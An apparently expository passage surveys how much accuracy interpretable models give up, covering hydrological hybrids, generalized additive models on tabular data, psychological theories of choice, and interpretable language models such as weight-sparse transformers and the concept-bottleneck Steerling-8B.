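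The comparison may also have favored the linear model in two ways. First, the networks and forests used default settings, and tuning might have improved them. Muckley and colleagues avoided tuning because it can improve scores on familiar data while making extrapolation worse. Second, in the extrapolation tests, they chose the linear model's feature using clusters that the black boxes did not use. This selected for features that work beyond the training clusters and may have given the linear model an unfair advantage. When they added the chosen feature to the black boxes' inputs, extrapolation improved or stayed the same in most cases, so a useful formula can supplement a flexible model instead of replacing it.

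### When the accuracy cost turned negative

In the river tests, structure helped most clearly when a whole region lacked gauges, though how much it helped depended on the weather data. The structure also has to include the processes that matter locally, and HBV is limited by its omission of glaciers and reservoirs. In the materials science tests, the linear formula almost always did better outside the training range for fish weight and the heat capacity of molecules, where a single feature captured most of the relationship.

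On familiar rivers, the interpretable models were usually still less accurate than the black-box models. When random catchments were left out of training, which type was more accurate depended on the data. For floods beyond the training range, the two types were about equally accurate in the controlled daily test. The hourly interpretable model appeared more accurate on these floods, but it used different weather data, so the size of its advantage is uncertain and it may not have had one.

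The hybrids that outperformed the LSTM in new regions also average sixteen copies of HBV. In Poudel and Steinschneider's test on random new catchments, using one copy with fixed parameters instead of sixteen lowered the median NSE by 0.09. That loss is larger than the hybrid's biggest lead over the LSTM in the US regional tests, none of which tested a hybrid with only one copy. A version of HBV simple enough for a person to follow might therefore have no advantage in new regions.

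## What does interpretability cost in fields without physical laws?

A hydrologist who builds conservation of mass into a model knows before training that real rivers obey it. A bank that wants an interpretable model of loan defaults has no such law, so it must choose the model's structure for some other reason. Researchers have measured how much accuracy models lose through such choices when predicting from tabular data about people and when predicting people's decisions.

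### A sum of curves

Medicine, credit and criminal justice rely heavily on tabular data, in which each row is a person and each column is a fact such as age or income. A popular readable model for such data is the generalized additive model, or GAM:

score = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

Each g is a curve that depends on one variable, and training finds its shape. For a yes-or-no outcome, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

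Suppose a GAM predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within two years. It has a base score b of −1.0 and two curves, with these illustrative values:

| Age | Added to score | Previous arrests | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 30 | +0.2 | 2 | +0.1 |
| 45 | −0.5 | 6 | +0.9 |
| 60 | −0.5 | 10 | +1.0 |

A 20-year-old with two previous arrests scores −0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 48%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores −1.4, or 20%. A reader can see that age accounts for the whole difference. The age curve falls and then levels off, a shape that a straight line cannot fit.

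The model adds the effects of its variables together, so going from two arrests to six raises the score by 0.8 at every age. If a long record is more predictive for a 20-year-old than for a 45-year-old, the GAM will be wrong about both. Modellers can add a surface for each pair of variables, which gives a GA²M, but 20 variables have 190 possible pairs.

### Why a simple model may exist

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate prediction generally requires complex models. He also described the *Rashomon effect*, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect undermines Breiman's claim about complexity.

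The argument concerns the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best. If the set includes every model whose predictions are within some distance of a complicated curve, it also includes smoother versions of that curve that stay within that distance. If the distance is large enough, one of them will probably be simple enough to read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves results of this kind under stated assumptions. According to Rudin, the main requirement is that simple models can closely approximate the complicated ones.

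Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that people with identical recorded facts can have different outcomes. Noise can enlarge the set by shrinking the accuracy gap between rules. Suppose a share q of outcomes, chosen at random, goes against the best possible rule. A simpler rule that disagrees with the best one in a share m of cases then has an error rate that is higher by m(1 − 2q). If m is 5%, the simpler rule loses 5 percentage points of accuracy when there is no noise but only 1 point when q is 40%. With 1,000 test cases, chance alone typically shifts the measured difference by about 0.7 points, so an analyst could easily miss the 1-point loss.

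Noise also makes complicated models harder to train. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes analysts responding to noise by choosing a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction of the candidates perform well. In the earlier example of a line and a ninth-degree polynomial, the polynomial needs 80 data points to catch up with the line, and 320 if the variance of the noise quadruples.

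Rudin's own experience fits the theory. Her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, some from the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple linear model. Engineers could read the simple model, and their comments helped the team fix the data, which improved accuracy. Rudin also cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores and found that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights.

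### When the argument fails

The argument depends on noise, and some problems have almost none. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a complicated function determines the labels exactly. Rudin counts image recognition and language among these low-noise problems, because a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and accepts that very complex networks dominate there.

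The scientific results mostly follow the same pattern. A spring formula cannot approach the accuracy of neural networks on nearly noiseless interatomic data, but straight-line fits are often more accurate than neural networks on noisy climate simulations.

How noisy a problem is also depends on the inputs. A patient's recovery may look random given seven columns of a table but be much more predictable from a scan. If a hospital starts to use scans, its simple model could therefore go from matching the accuracy of more complex models to being substantially less accurate than they are.

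A large Rashomon set also makes it harder to learn about the world from any one model. Breiman imagined two statisticians whose models fit the same data equally well but lead to opposite conclusions about what causes the outcome. Readable models have this problem too. A GAM shows exactly how it reached a prediction, but an equally accurate GAM might give age half as much weight and income twice as much. Rudin proposes using one readable model for prediction and measuring a variable's importance across many good models.

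### What the tabular comparisons found

The largest body of evidence comes from *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), a review of 143 papers covering 430 datasets. The original researchers judged the neural network better on 27% of the datasets, the generalised additive model (GAM) better on 19%, and the two equivalent on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest. When Doohan and colleagues analysed the published scores, they found no consistent advantage for either model. Networks tended to do better on larger datasets, though this advantage shrank over time.

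Only 35% of the datasets came with enough detail to count a network's parameters, and these networks were tiny, with a median of 21 parameters, not counting the input layer. The median dataset had 1,400 rows and seven predictors. The review is therefore good evidence that GAMs are about as accurate as small networks on small tables, but weak evidence about modern methods. The results also depended heavily on which paper they came from. After Doohan and colleagues accounted for features such as sample size and year, at least three quarters of the remaining variation was between papers rather than between datasets in the same paper.

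In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of GAM on 20 datasets against stronger competitors, five black boxes that included random forests and boosted trees (models that add up many small decision trees). The GAMs were competitive.

In November 2026, *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test, running a new GA²M on TALENT, a public benchmark of 300 tabular datasets with published results for about 30 other methods. Without any tuning of its settings, the model ranked 11th of 29 in regression, where the target is a number, and 7th of 32 in classification. The best black boxes are still ahead, but the readable model is more accurate than most of its competitors. Ranks do not measure the size of the gaps. On average the GA²M was only just better than an ordinary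 neural network, and Dimitriadis and colleagues describe the leading methods' results as comparable.

### Can people read the accurate versions?

This GA²M is much harder to read than the two curves in the prison example because it includes every pair of variables and builds each curve and surface from pieces at three levels of detail, the finest with 64 points. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a version without pairs did worse.

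*BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the surfaces in standard GA²Ms are often too irregular for anyone to meaningfully interpret or check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts every surface to a simple lopsided hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as a GAM with single-variable curves and nearly as accurate as the GA²Ms. GA²Ms therefore seem to get some of their accuracy from detail that people cannot use, so benchmark ranks understate how much accuracy is lost by requiring a model that people can check.

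Accuracy also depends on which interpretable model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 such models on 216 datasets and includes no black boxes. In regression, boosted GAMs and symbolic regression clearly led. In classification, the ranking varied so much between datasets that no method was reliably best. Rudin's theory would predict this if many of the classification problems were noisy, but the benchmark did not test that explanation.

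### New conditions and new competitors

Smooth curves might also help models predict in regions with no training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this on 22 datasets by cutting a connected region out of each, training on the rest and testing inside the gap. They used an automatic search to look for the regions that were hardest to predict. They compared their GA²M with LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method.

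The GA²M lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the datasets. Its R² (the share of variation explained) fell by 0.25 less on average, but two datasets account for more than half of that figure, and the median difference was 0.12. The researchers had also dropped the datasets on which both models failed in the gap. The comparison included only one other model, so the results are encouraging but limited evidence that additive structure helps in new conditions.

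Tabular foundation models could widen the gap again. The best known, TabPFN, is a large network pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the others without further training. The comparisons above do not show whether it is substantially more accurate than GAMs. Kruschel and colleagues included no such model, Doohan and colleagues stopped collecting papers in November 2024, and the leading TALENT methods that Dimitriadis and colleagues name all train afresh on each table.

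Foundation models may also improve readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which takes a new table and produces all of a GAM's curves in a single step. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses foundation models to choose which pairs of variables a GAM should include. In both cases the final model is still a GAM, so a person can read it without understanding the network that helped build it.

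### Theories of risky choice

Psychology has theories that can play the role of a physical law, although nobody knows in advance whether they are true. Suppose someone must choose between a 50% chance of $16 and a certain $7. The simplest theory says that people prefer the higher average payoff, which is $8 for the gamble. *Expected utility theory* replaces each payoff x with its subjective value u(x). If u is the square root, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the certain $7 is worth 2.65, so the person takes the $7. *Prospect theory* also replaces each probability p with a subjective weight w(p):

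value of a gamble = Σ w(p) × u(x)

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as any earlier study. They turned each theory into a constrained neural network. In the prospect theory version, training could give u and w any shape, but the network had to combine them by the formula above. An unconstrained network received all the payoffs and probabilities and could combine them in any way.

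The table shows how often each model favoured the same gamble as most participants, on pairs left out of training.

| Model | What training could choose | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | u | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | u and w | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two versions of u, two of w, and when to use each | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Everything | 84.81% |

Prospect theory is about 2.5 percentage points less accurate than an unconstrained neural network. Most of that gap comes from its assumption that people value each gamble without regard to the other. Peterson and colleagues dropped that assumption but kept much of the rest of the theory in a model called the mixture of theories, which reduced the gap to 0.7 points. The mixture had slightly lower squared error than the network.

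The value of the constraints depended on the amount of data. With a few hundred pairs of gambles, as in earlier experiments, hand-written theories generally predicted better than the neural networks. With about a quarter of the new data, a learned u predicted better than every hand-written version, and the unconstrained network eventually outperformed all the classic theories. The modern variant of prospect theory predicts better than the original on small datasets, which may explain its popularity, but worse on large ones. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists' theories have stayed simple partly because their experiments were small.

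In the mixture of theories, separate networks take both gambles as input and determine how to blend the two versions of u and of w. This resembles the hydrological hybrids in which a network resets the parameters every day, but the networks here are far more constrained because they can only blend curves that stay the same for all gambles. One learned version of u gives losses extra weight, as prospect theory does, and the other treats gains and losses alike. A person can plot both versions, but it is less clear why the network gives more weight to one of them for a particular pair of gambles. The researchers had to work out afterwards that the largest and smallest payoffs and their spread were the best predictors of this weighting.

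### Is the network learning psychology or carelessness?

The data may have exaggerated how much accuracy the classic theories give up. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) found that when one gamble was plainly better than the other, choices in Peterson and colleagues' online data were closer to an even split than in other datasets. They found evidence that the online participants chose more randomly.

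Peterson and colleagues had found that such pairs were among those where the classic theory lagged furthest behind the unconstrained network, and their mixture treats them as a special case with a fixed probability. If inattentive participants produced the pattern, some of the network's advantage came from predicting inattention. Similarly, LSTMs in hydrology gained some of their lead by correcting errors in rainfall records. In both fields, a flexible model can lower its error by learning how people collected the data, which a theory of rivers or of choice need not cover.

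A theory can also improve predictions without making the final model readable. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports a method that trains a network on artificial choices generated by psychological theories and then on a small set of real ones. The networks set new records on two benchmarks. So when data are scarce, researchers can get much of the benefit of a theory without using an interpretable model.

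### Learning from rewards

In another kind of experiment, people choose repeatedly between options whose payoffs drift over time. The standard theory says that they keep a running value for each option:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

If an option has a value of 50 and pays 70 points, a learning rate of 0.3 raises its value to 56.

*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) tested this theory on 862 people who made about 618,000 choices among four options. The best classic model, which also allows for forgetting and habit, predicted 60.6% of new participants' choices, while an unconstrained recurrent network predicted 68.3%. This 7.7-point gap is three times the gap for prospect theory.

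The researchers then replaced the classic equations with small neural networks but kept the structure, including one running value per option. Accuracy hardly changed, at 60.8%, and the networks learned almost the same linear rule for updating values. The equations were therefore about as good as that structure allowed. The model lacked memory, because one number per option cannot record, for example, that a payoff has been falling for several turns. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that successful models need separate, flexible memory variables that keep a richer record of the past.

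This result is also a warning about the tests for hydrological hybrids, which treated steady parameters as evidence in favour of a structure. Here, a flexible network learned the textbook rule inside a structure that was badly incomplete. Its only inputs were the latest reward and the old value, so it could not compensate for what was missing. Comparing the model with an unconstrained network revealed the problem.

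### Small size as the only constraint

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks on the choices of individual animals and people without imposing any theory. They gave each network very few units, the numbers it carries from one choice to the next. The units have no meanings assigned in advance, so researchers still have to interpret them after training, which is feasible because there are so few.

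With one unit and two options, a researcher can plot the whole strategy. The horizontal axis shows how strongly the animal currently prefers option A, and the vertical axis shows how much that preference changes after a choice. Each combination of choice and reward has its own set of points. If a reward for A raises a neutral preference a lot but a strong one only slightly, the animal's learning rate depends on its current preference. The plots revealed patterns like this that the classic models had missed.

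Restricting networks to between one and four units did not measurably reduce their accuracy in predicting the choices of monkeys, rats and mice, and these tiny networks outperformed more than 30 classic models. They needed more data than the classic models, however, and overtook them only after 500 to 3,000 choices per animal. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this requirement by training a large network on all the animals and then training a tiny one to imitate it for each individual. For one mouse, 350 choices were then enough.

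Human participants made only 150 to 200 choices each, so the researchers used the same method. The best networks had 5 to 20 units. Networks with two to four units were less accurate, but still outperformed classic models that track the same number of variables. A 20-dimensional strategy can't be plotted, so for human participants, limiting the model to a strategy that fits on a page reduces accuracy.

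Centaur, at the opposite extreme, is a large language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychological experiments, all described in words. It can therefore predict behaviour in many kinds of task, whereas Peterson and colleagues' mixture covers only gambles. Critics object that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it, and that a language model may get the right answer by a process quite unlike human thought. Centaur's accuracy could still serve as a target for readable theories, as the LSTM's did for CaRT+.

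### Who can tell whether the structure is true?

| What takes the place of a physical law | How to test it | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Additive effects | Add pairs of variables, and ask experts about each curve | None consistently against small networks; some against the best modern methods |
| Prospect theory | Compare with less constrained networks | 2.5 points |
| Mixture of theories | Compare with less constrained networks | 0.7 points |
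| One running value per option | Compare with less constrained networks | 7.7 points |
| Small size | Compare with larger networks | None for animals with 1–4 units; people need 5–20 |

These tests all depend on data, whereas a hydrologist needs no data to be sure that mass is conserved. An expert can add some outside knowledge by examining a GAM's curves. For example, a doctor may notice that one makes no medical sense. But a plausible curve can still be wrong. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a GAM built from simple rules, warns that such rules may reflect bias or quirks of measurement and that nobody should treat them as medical thresholds until experts have validated them.

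Some structures are too flexible for accuracy to test. Ma, Liang and Li (2026), in *Behavior Learning (BL)*, build models in which people maximise utility subject to constraints such as a budget. They prove that any optimisation problem can take this form, and that a large enough model of this kind can approximate any continuous pattern of responses. An accurate fit is therefore no evidence that people really maximise utility, just as the single bucket's accuracy was no evidence about soil when a network could reset it every day. Ma and colleagues add that the data usually do not uniquely determine the interpretation of a readable model. They offer a restricted version of their model that avoids this problem under certain mathematical conditions.

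The lack of a physical law matters most where there are no data. A mass-conserving model cannot create water, even in a storm larger than any on record. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted their GA²M's curves and surfaces and found that some bent sharply in regions with no training examples. A reader can see such a bend and distrust it, which is harder to do with a black box, but the additivity assumption does not determine what the curve should be there.

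## What does interpretability by design cost in language models?

Nobody has found a short equation or a sum of curves that can generate fluent text, so developers who want a readable language model keep the neural network and constrain it. Some remove most of its connections so that a person can trace the rest. Others make its predictions depend on variables that people have named. Removing connections currently multiplies the computation by at least a hundred. Named variables seem to add much less computation, but the largest model that uses them also relies on many unnamed ones.

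### Why ordinary units are hard to read

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called channels, often thousands, and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from one token's channels to another's. Neurons combine the channels of a single token and add the result back. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to almost every channel.

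Most neurons in a language model respond to a mixture of unrelated things. A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them with overlapping sets of neurons.

A model with two channels can represent three concepts, such as French text, computer code and legal language, as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. A neuron can detect French by reading the first channel, which is 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two, and ignoring negative values. This works well if the concepts rarely occur together, but in a French contract the legal direction lowers the reading to 0.5. The second channel is positive for code, negative for legal language and zero for French, so it has no simple meaning.

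Superposition also suggests why a readable model might be less accurate. If every concept needs its own unit, a network of a given size can store fewer concepts.

### Why a small gap in loss can be expensive

Developers score language models by their loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39 nats. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. The rest is the reducible loss, which falls slowly as developers use more computation, C, for training:

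reducible loss = A × C^(−0.05)

Suppose an unconstrained model's reducible loss is A × C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, A is a constant, and the exponent is only illustrative. The *compute-equivalent cost* of an interpretable model is how many times as much computation it needs to match the unconstrained one. If its reducible loss is 6% higher at the same C and falls with the same exponent, the multiplier m must satisfy 1.06 × m^(−0.05) = 1. This gives m = 1.06^20, or about 3.2.

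| Extra reducible loss | Compute needed to recover it, exponent 0.05 | Compute needed, exponent 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6% | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 6.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 26% | about 100 times | about 10 times |

Closing a small gap takes a lot of computation because the exponent is small. The interatomic potentials that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested had larger exponents, so closing a 6% gap there would take only 1.2 to 1.5 times as much computation.

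The percentages refer to reducible loss, so a gap looks larger than it would as a percentage of total loss. If a model has a loss of 3.0 nats, of which 1.9 are irreducible, a 6% rise in the other 1.1 adds 0.066 nats, or 2.2% of the total.

Real exponents depend on the data, the kind of model and how researchers calculate the loss. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, calculated the loss of the same models in four ways and got total-loss exponents from 0.039 to 0.071. With these exponents, closing a 6% gap in total loss would take 2.3 to 4.5 times as much computation.

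### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then connects to only a few channels, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept across many of them.

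The models learned to predict Python code, and most had eight layers and 2,048 channels. To find out how the models worked, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. One task was to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark.

For each task, an automatic search removes as many units as it can while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. It removes a unit by fixing it at its average value, so the unit no longer carries information about the text. The remaining units and their connections are the *circuit* for that task.

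At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, whether single or double, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. That value determines the closing mark.

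Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so the same bracket counts for less in a longer text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would treat nested lists as simple ones if they were long enough. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a small circuit alone, because the researchers had not used this behaviour to find the circuit.

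The researchers picked these circuits for detailed study because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. Circuits for harder tasks still contain units that mix several concepts. Fixing the removed units at their averages is also a fairly lenient test. The circuits do not fully pass stricter tests that replace each unit's value with values it takes on other texts.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense models used for comparison, which included Pythia-70m, a small public language model.

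### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, a sparse model would have a reducible loss 26% to 41% higher than a dense model trained with the same computation.

Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply such blocks, and about 60 trillion in its other units. When a matrix has only a few nonzero weights scattered through it, the processor must either use the slower units or waste most of its multiplications on zeros.

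Better software and training methods could make sparse models more efficient. For example, many neurons in the current models stop responding to anything during training, which better methods might prevent. But Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models can never match the hardware efficiency of dense ones, even on specially designed chips, because those chips need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. They conclude that nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

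They have therefore also tried using sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model along with small translators, called bridges, that convert its internal values into those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. This is a form of post hoc interpretation, with the sparse model as a proxy for the dense one.

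### Cheaper kinds of structure

Limiting how many neurons are active at once may reduce performance less than removing weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model in which only the most active neurons in each layer pass on a signal. Most neurons then respond to a single concept. They score 0.866 on an automated test of how well short descriptions match their activity. A curve fitted to the results suggests that a moderate increase in the number of neurons can make up for having very few active at once.

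In 2022, Elhage and colleagues tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing only the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. Their softmax linear unit makes neurons suppress one another, so fewer are strongly active at once.

*Mixture-of-experts* models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. This saves computation, but each expert is a dense network. Gao and colleagues suggest combining experts with sparse weights, which might reduce the computation sparse models need and make them easier to interpret.

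Backpack language models give each word several fixed vectors that act like its senses, and predict the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. A person can examine the vectors, but an ordinary neural network computes the weights.

### Passing predictions through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer that forces a model's prediction to pass through variables with human-given names. Suppose a model judges whether a film review is favourable. It first estimates how much the review praises the acting and the plot, say 0.9 and 0.2, and then calculates a score:

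score = 2 × acting + 1 × plot − 1.5

The score is 0.5, so the model classifies the review as favourable, and a reader can see that the acting determined the result. But the model has no variable for the music, even if the reviewer cared most about it. *CLMN* (2025) reports that concept bottleneck models often perform worse than the same models without the concept layer, because the concepts do not capture everything useful in the input.

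Researchers have extended the method from small classification tasks to larger ones. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies it to both classifying and generating text. Its classifiers handle datasets of more than 500,000 examples without the expense of using a large language model to label the concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024), the text is a protein's sequence of amino acids, and the concepts are properties of the whole protein. A designer can change the value of a property to steer which amino acids the model proposes.

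Ordinary text covers too many subjects for any fixed list of named concepts, so developers usually add unlabeled variables, which let the model use information the list misses.

Named variables can also carry unlabelled information, a problem known as *concept leakage*. For example, a variable called "legal language" might be 0.91 for contracts and 0.93 for court rulings. Later layers can use the difference to predict different words, while a user sees only that the text is legal. Training encourages leakage because extra information that improves predictions lowers the loss.

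Madsen and colleagues found a case where this kind of pressure seems to have made the concept names less accurate without affecting performance. During training, they sometimes replaced the model's own concept values with the correct labels, so that later layers could not learn to depend on hidden information. In one version they kept doing this half the time, and in another they gradually stopped. The two versions performed equally well on language tasks. But when a separate language model rated how well each concept's name matched the words it promoted, the averages were about 3.7 out of 5 in the first version and 2.6 in the second. As with a hydrological hybrid that stops using its groundwater store, a named variable in a language model can stop meaning what its name says without making the model's predictions worse.

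### Steerling-8B and its unnamed remainder

The largest concept bottleneck model is Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs announced its release in February 2026 and called it the first inherently interpretable language model (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). Unlike most language models, it is a diffusion model, which fills in the missing tokens of a 64-token block in any order.

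Guide Labs used an automatic system to label the training text with 33,732 concepts, such as state elections and Mediterranean cuisine. The model also has 101,196 unlabelled concepts, whose meanings emerge in training. After the last transformer layer, a concept module splits the model's internal state into three parts:

internal state = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

Each concept adds a fixed vector multiplied by its current strength. The model's last step is linear, so the score of every possible token also splits exactly into three parts. If the token "olive" gets 3 points from labelled concepts, 4 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the residual, the concepts together supply 7/8 of its score.

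By this measure, Steerling's concepts supplied 0.876 of its scores on average before instruction training, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. But the measure counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so "olive" would get the same result if labelled concepts supplied 0.1 points and unlabelled ones 6.9. The figure therefore does not show how much of a prediction comes from labelled concepts. People can try to name the unlabelled ones after training, but that is again post hoc interpretation.

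The residual is what remains after the module subtracts all the concepts from the internal state. Adding it back restores the original state exactly, so in normal use the module doesn't limit what the model can predict. Training pushes the model to use concepts by penalising poor concept estimates and randomly suppressing the residual.

Removing the residual makes the design stricter, but it lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter network's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, from about 36% to 31%. Guessing among the four endings gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because they did not know how this loss would grow with model size.

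The result is hard to reconcile with an earlier account from the same company. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described a module with no residual and reported that models performed almost equally well with and without the module. They called interpretability a small "fixed tax".

Even a perfect concept module would explain only the end of the calculation. It can show that "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score of "olive", but 32 ordinary transformer layers compute how strongly that concept is active. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's summary of its technical report, therefore describes Steerling as "not a fully transparent model".

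### Do the named concepts control the output?

If a concept drives the output, strengthening it should change the text in a predictable way. Madsen and colleagues tested this on 72 concepts by adding each concept's vector to the model's internal states. They compared the results with those from describing the concept in the prompt. A language model rated the output from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and for how well it read.

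| Method | Concept expressed | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding the vector, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Adding the vector expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but produced worse text. Before the further training, about a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active in the module, however strong the intervention. The researchers traced this to the absence of such interventions from the model's earlier training. The further training included examples of them, which on a small scale improved steering without reducing performance on other tasks. So users can lack reliable control over a concept that has a name and a vector until developers also train the model for steering.

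Instruction training slightly raised the share of scores that came from concepts, to 0.893. But it also nearly doubled the statistical overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, making it harder to tell which of them is responsible for a prediction.

### What the concept module costs

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the module reduces performance by training models with and without it on the same data. They did this for diffusion models and for ordinary models that predict one token at a time. In both cases, they describe the reduction as small and constant across scales.

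In the fitted curves, total loss fell slightly faster with computation for models with the concept module than for those without it, so the offset between them was not quite fixed. For ordinary models, the exponent was 0.070 with the module and 0.060 without it. For diffusion models, it was 0.072 with the module and 0.053 without it. The concept models' loss therefore fell by 2% to 4% relative to that of the other models with every tenfold increase in computation. If that continued, the concept models would eventually have the lower loss.

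Madsen and colleagues do not expect this. Every model has the same number of concepts, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest network and 4% of Steerling. This makes the smallest concept models unusually weak, so the improvement with size looks steeper than it probably is. The results are good evidence that the cost did not grow over the range of sizes tested, but weak evidence of how large it would be in bigger models.

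That range ended at about 3 × 10²⁰ operations for the concept models and 10²⁰ for the others. Training Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest of these concept models. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The 4% error is small for such a long extrapolation, but too large to rule out that the module raises the loss by a few percent. The prediction also applies only to models with the module, so it doesn't show how well an ordinary model of the same size would have done.

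Madsen and colleagues compared the full-size Steerling with other developers' models rather than with an identical model that lacked the module. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Model | Training compute compared with Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 times | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 times | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 times | 61.8 |
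| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 times | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 times | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 times | 60.0 |

Steerling beats two models that used twice as much computation, so an interpretable model of this size can be useful. But LLaDA, the other diffusion model in the table, used about as much computation as those two and scores ten points higher than Steerling. Steerling's training, rather than its concept module, may explain this gap. Its training data contained little mathematics or code, and its developers found that hiding too many tokens late in training had damaged its knowledge, though further training repaired some of the damage. Because the models differ in so many ways, the table cannot show how much extra computation would make up for any accuracy lost to the module.

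### How far the tests are from leading models

| Design | Largest test | Measured cost | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Wider networks improve the trade-off, but the trend in the multiplier is unknown |
| Concept module with a residual | 8 billion parameters, with matched comparisons only in much smaller runs | A small increase in loss | Did not grow in the matched comparisons |
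| Concept module without a residual | 1.5 billion parameters in the ablation | HellaSwag accuracy of 31% instead of 36% | Unknown |

Gao and colleagues found that widening a sparse network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller. Making the network sparser at a fixed width also made its circuits smaller but raised its loss. However, the researchers could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still describes this as a challenge.

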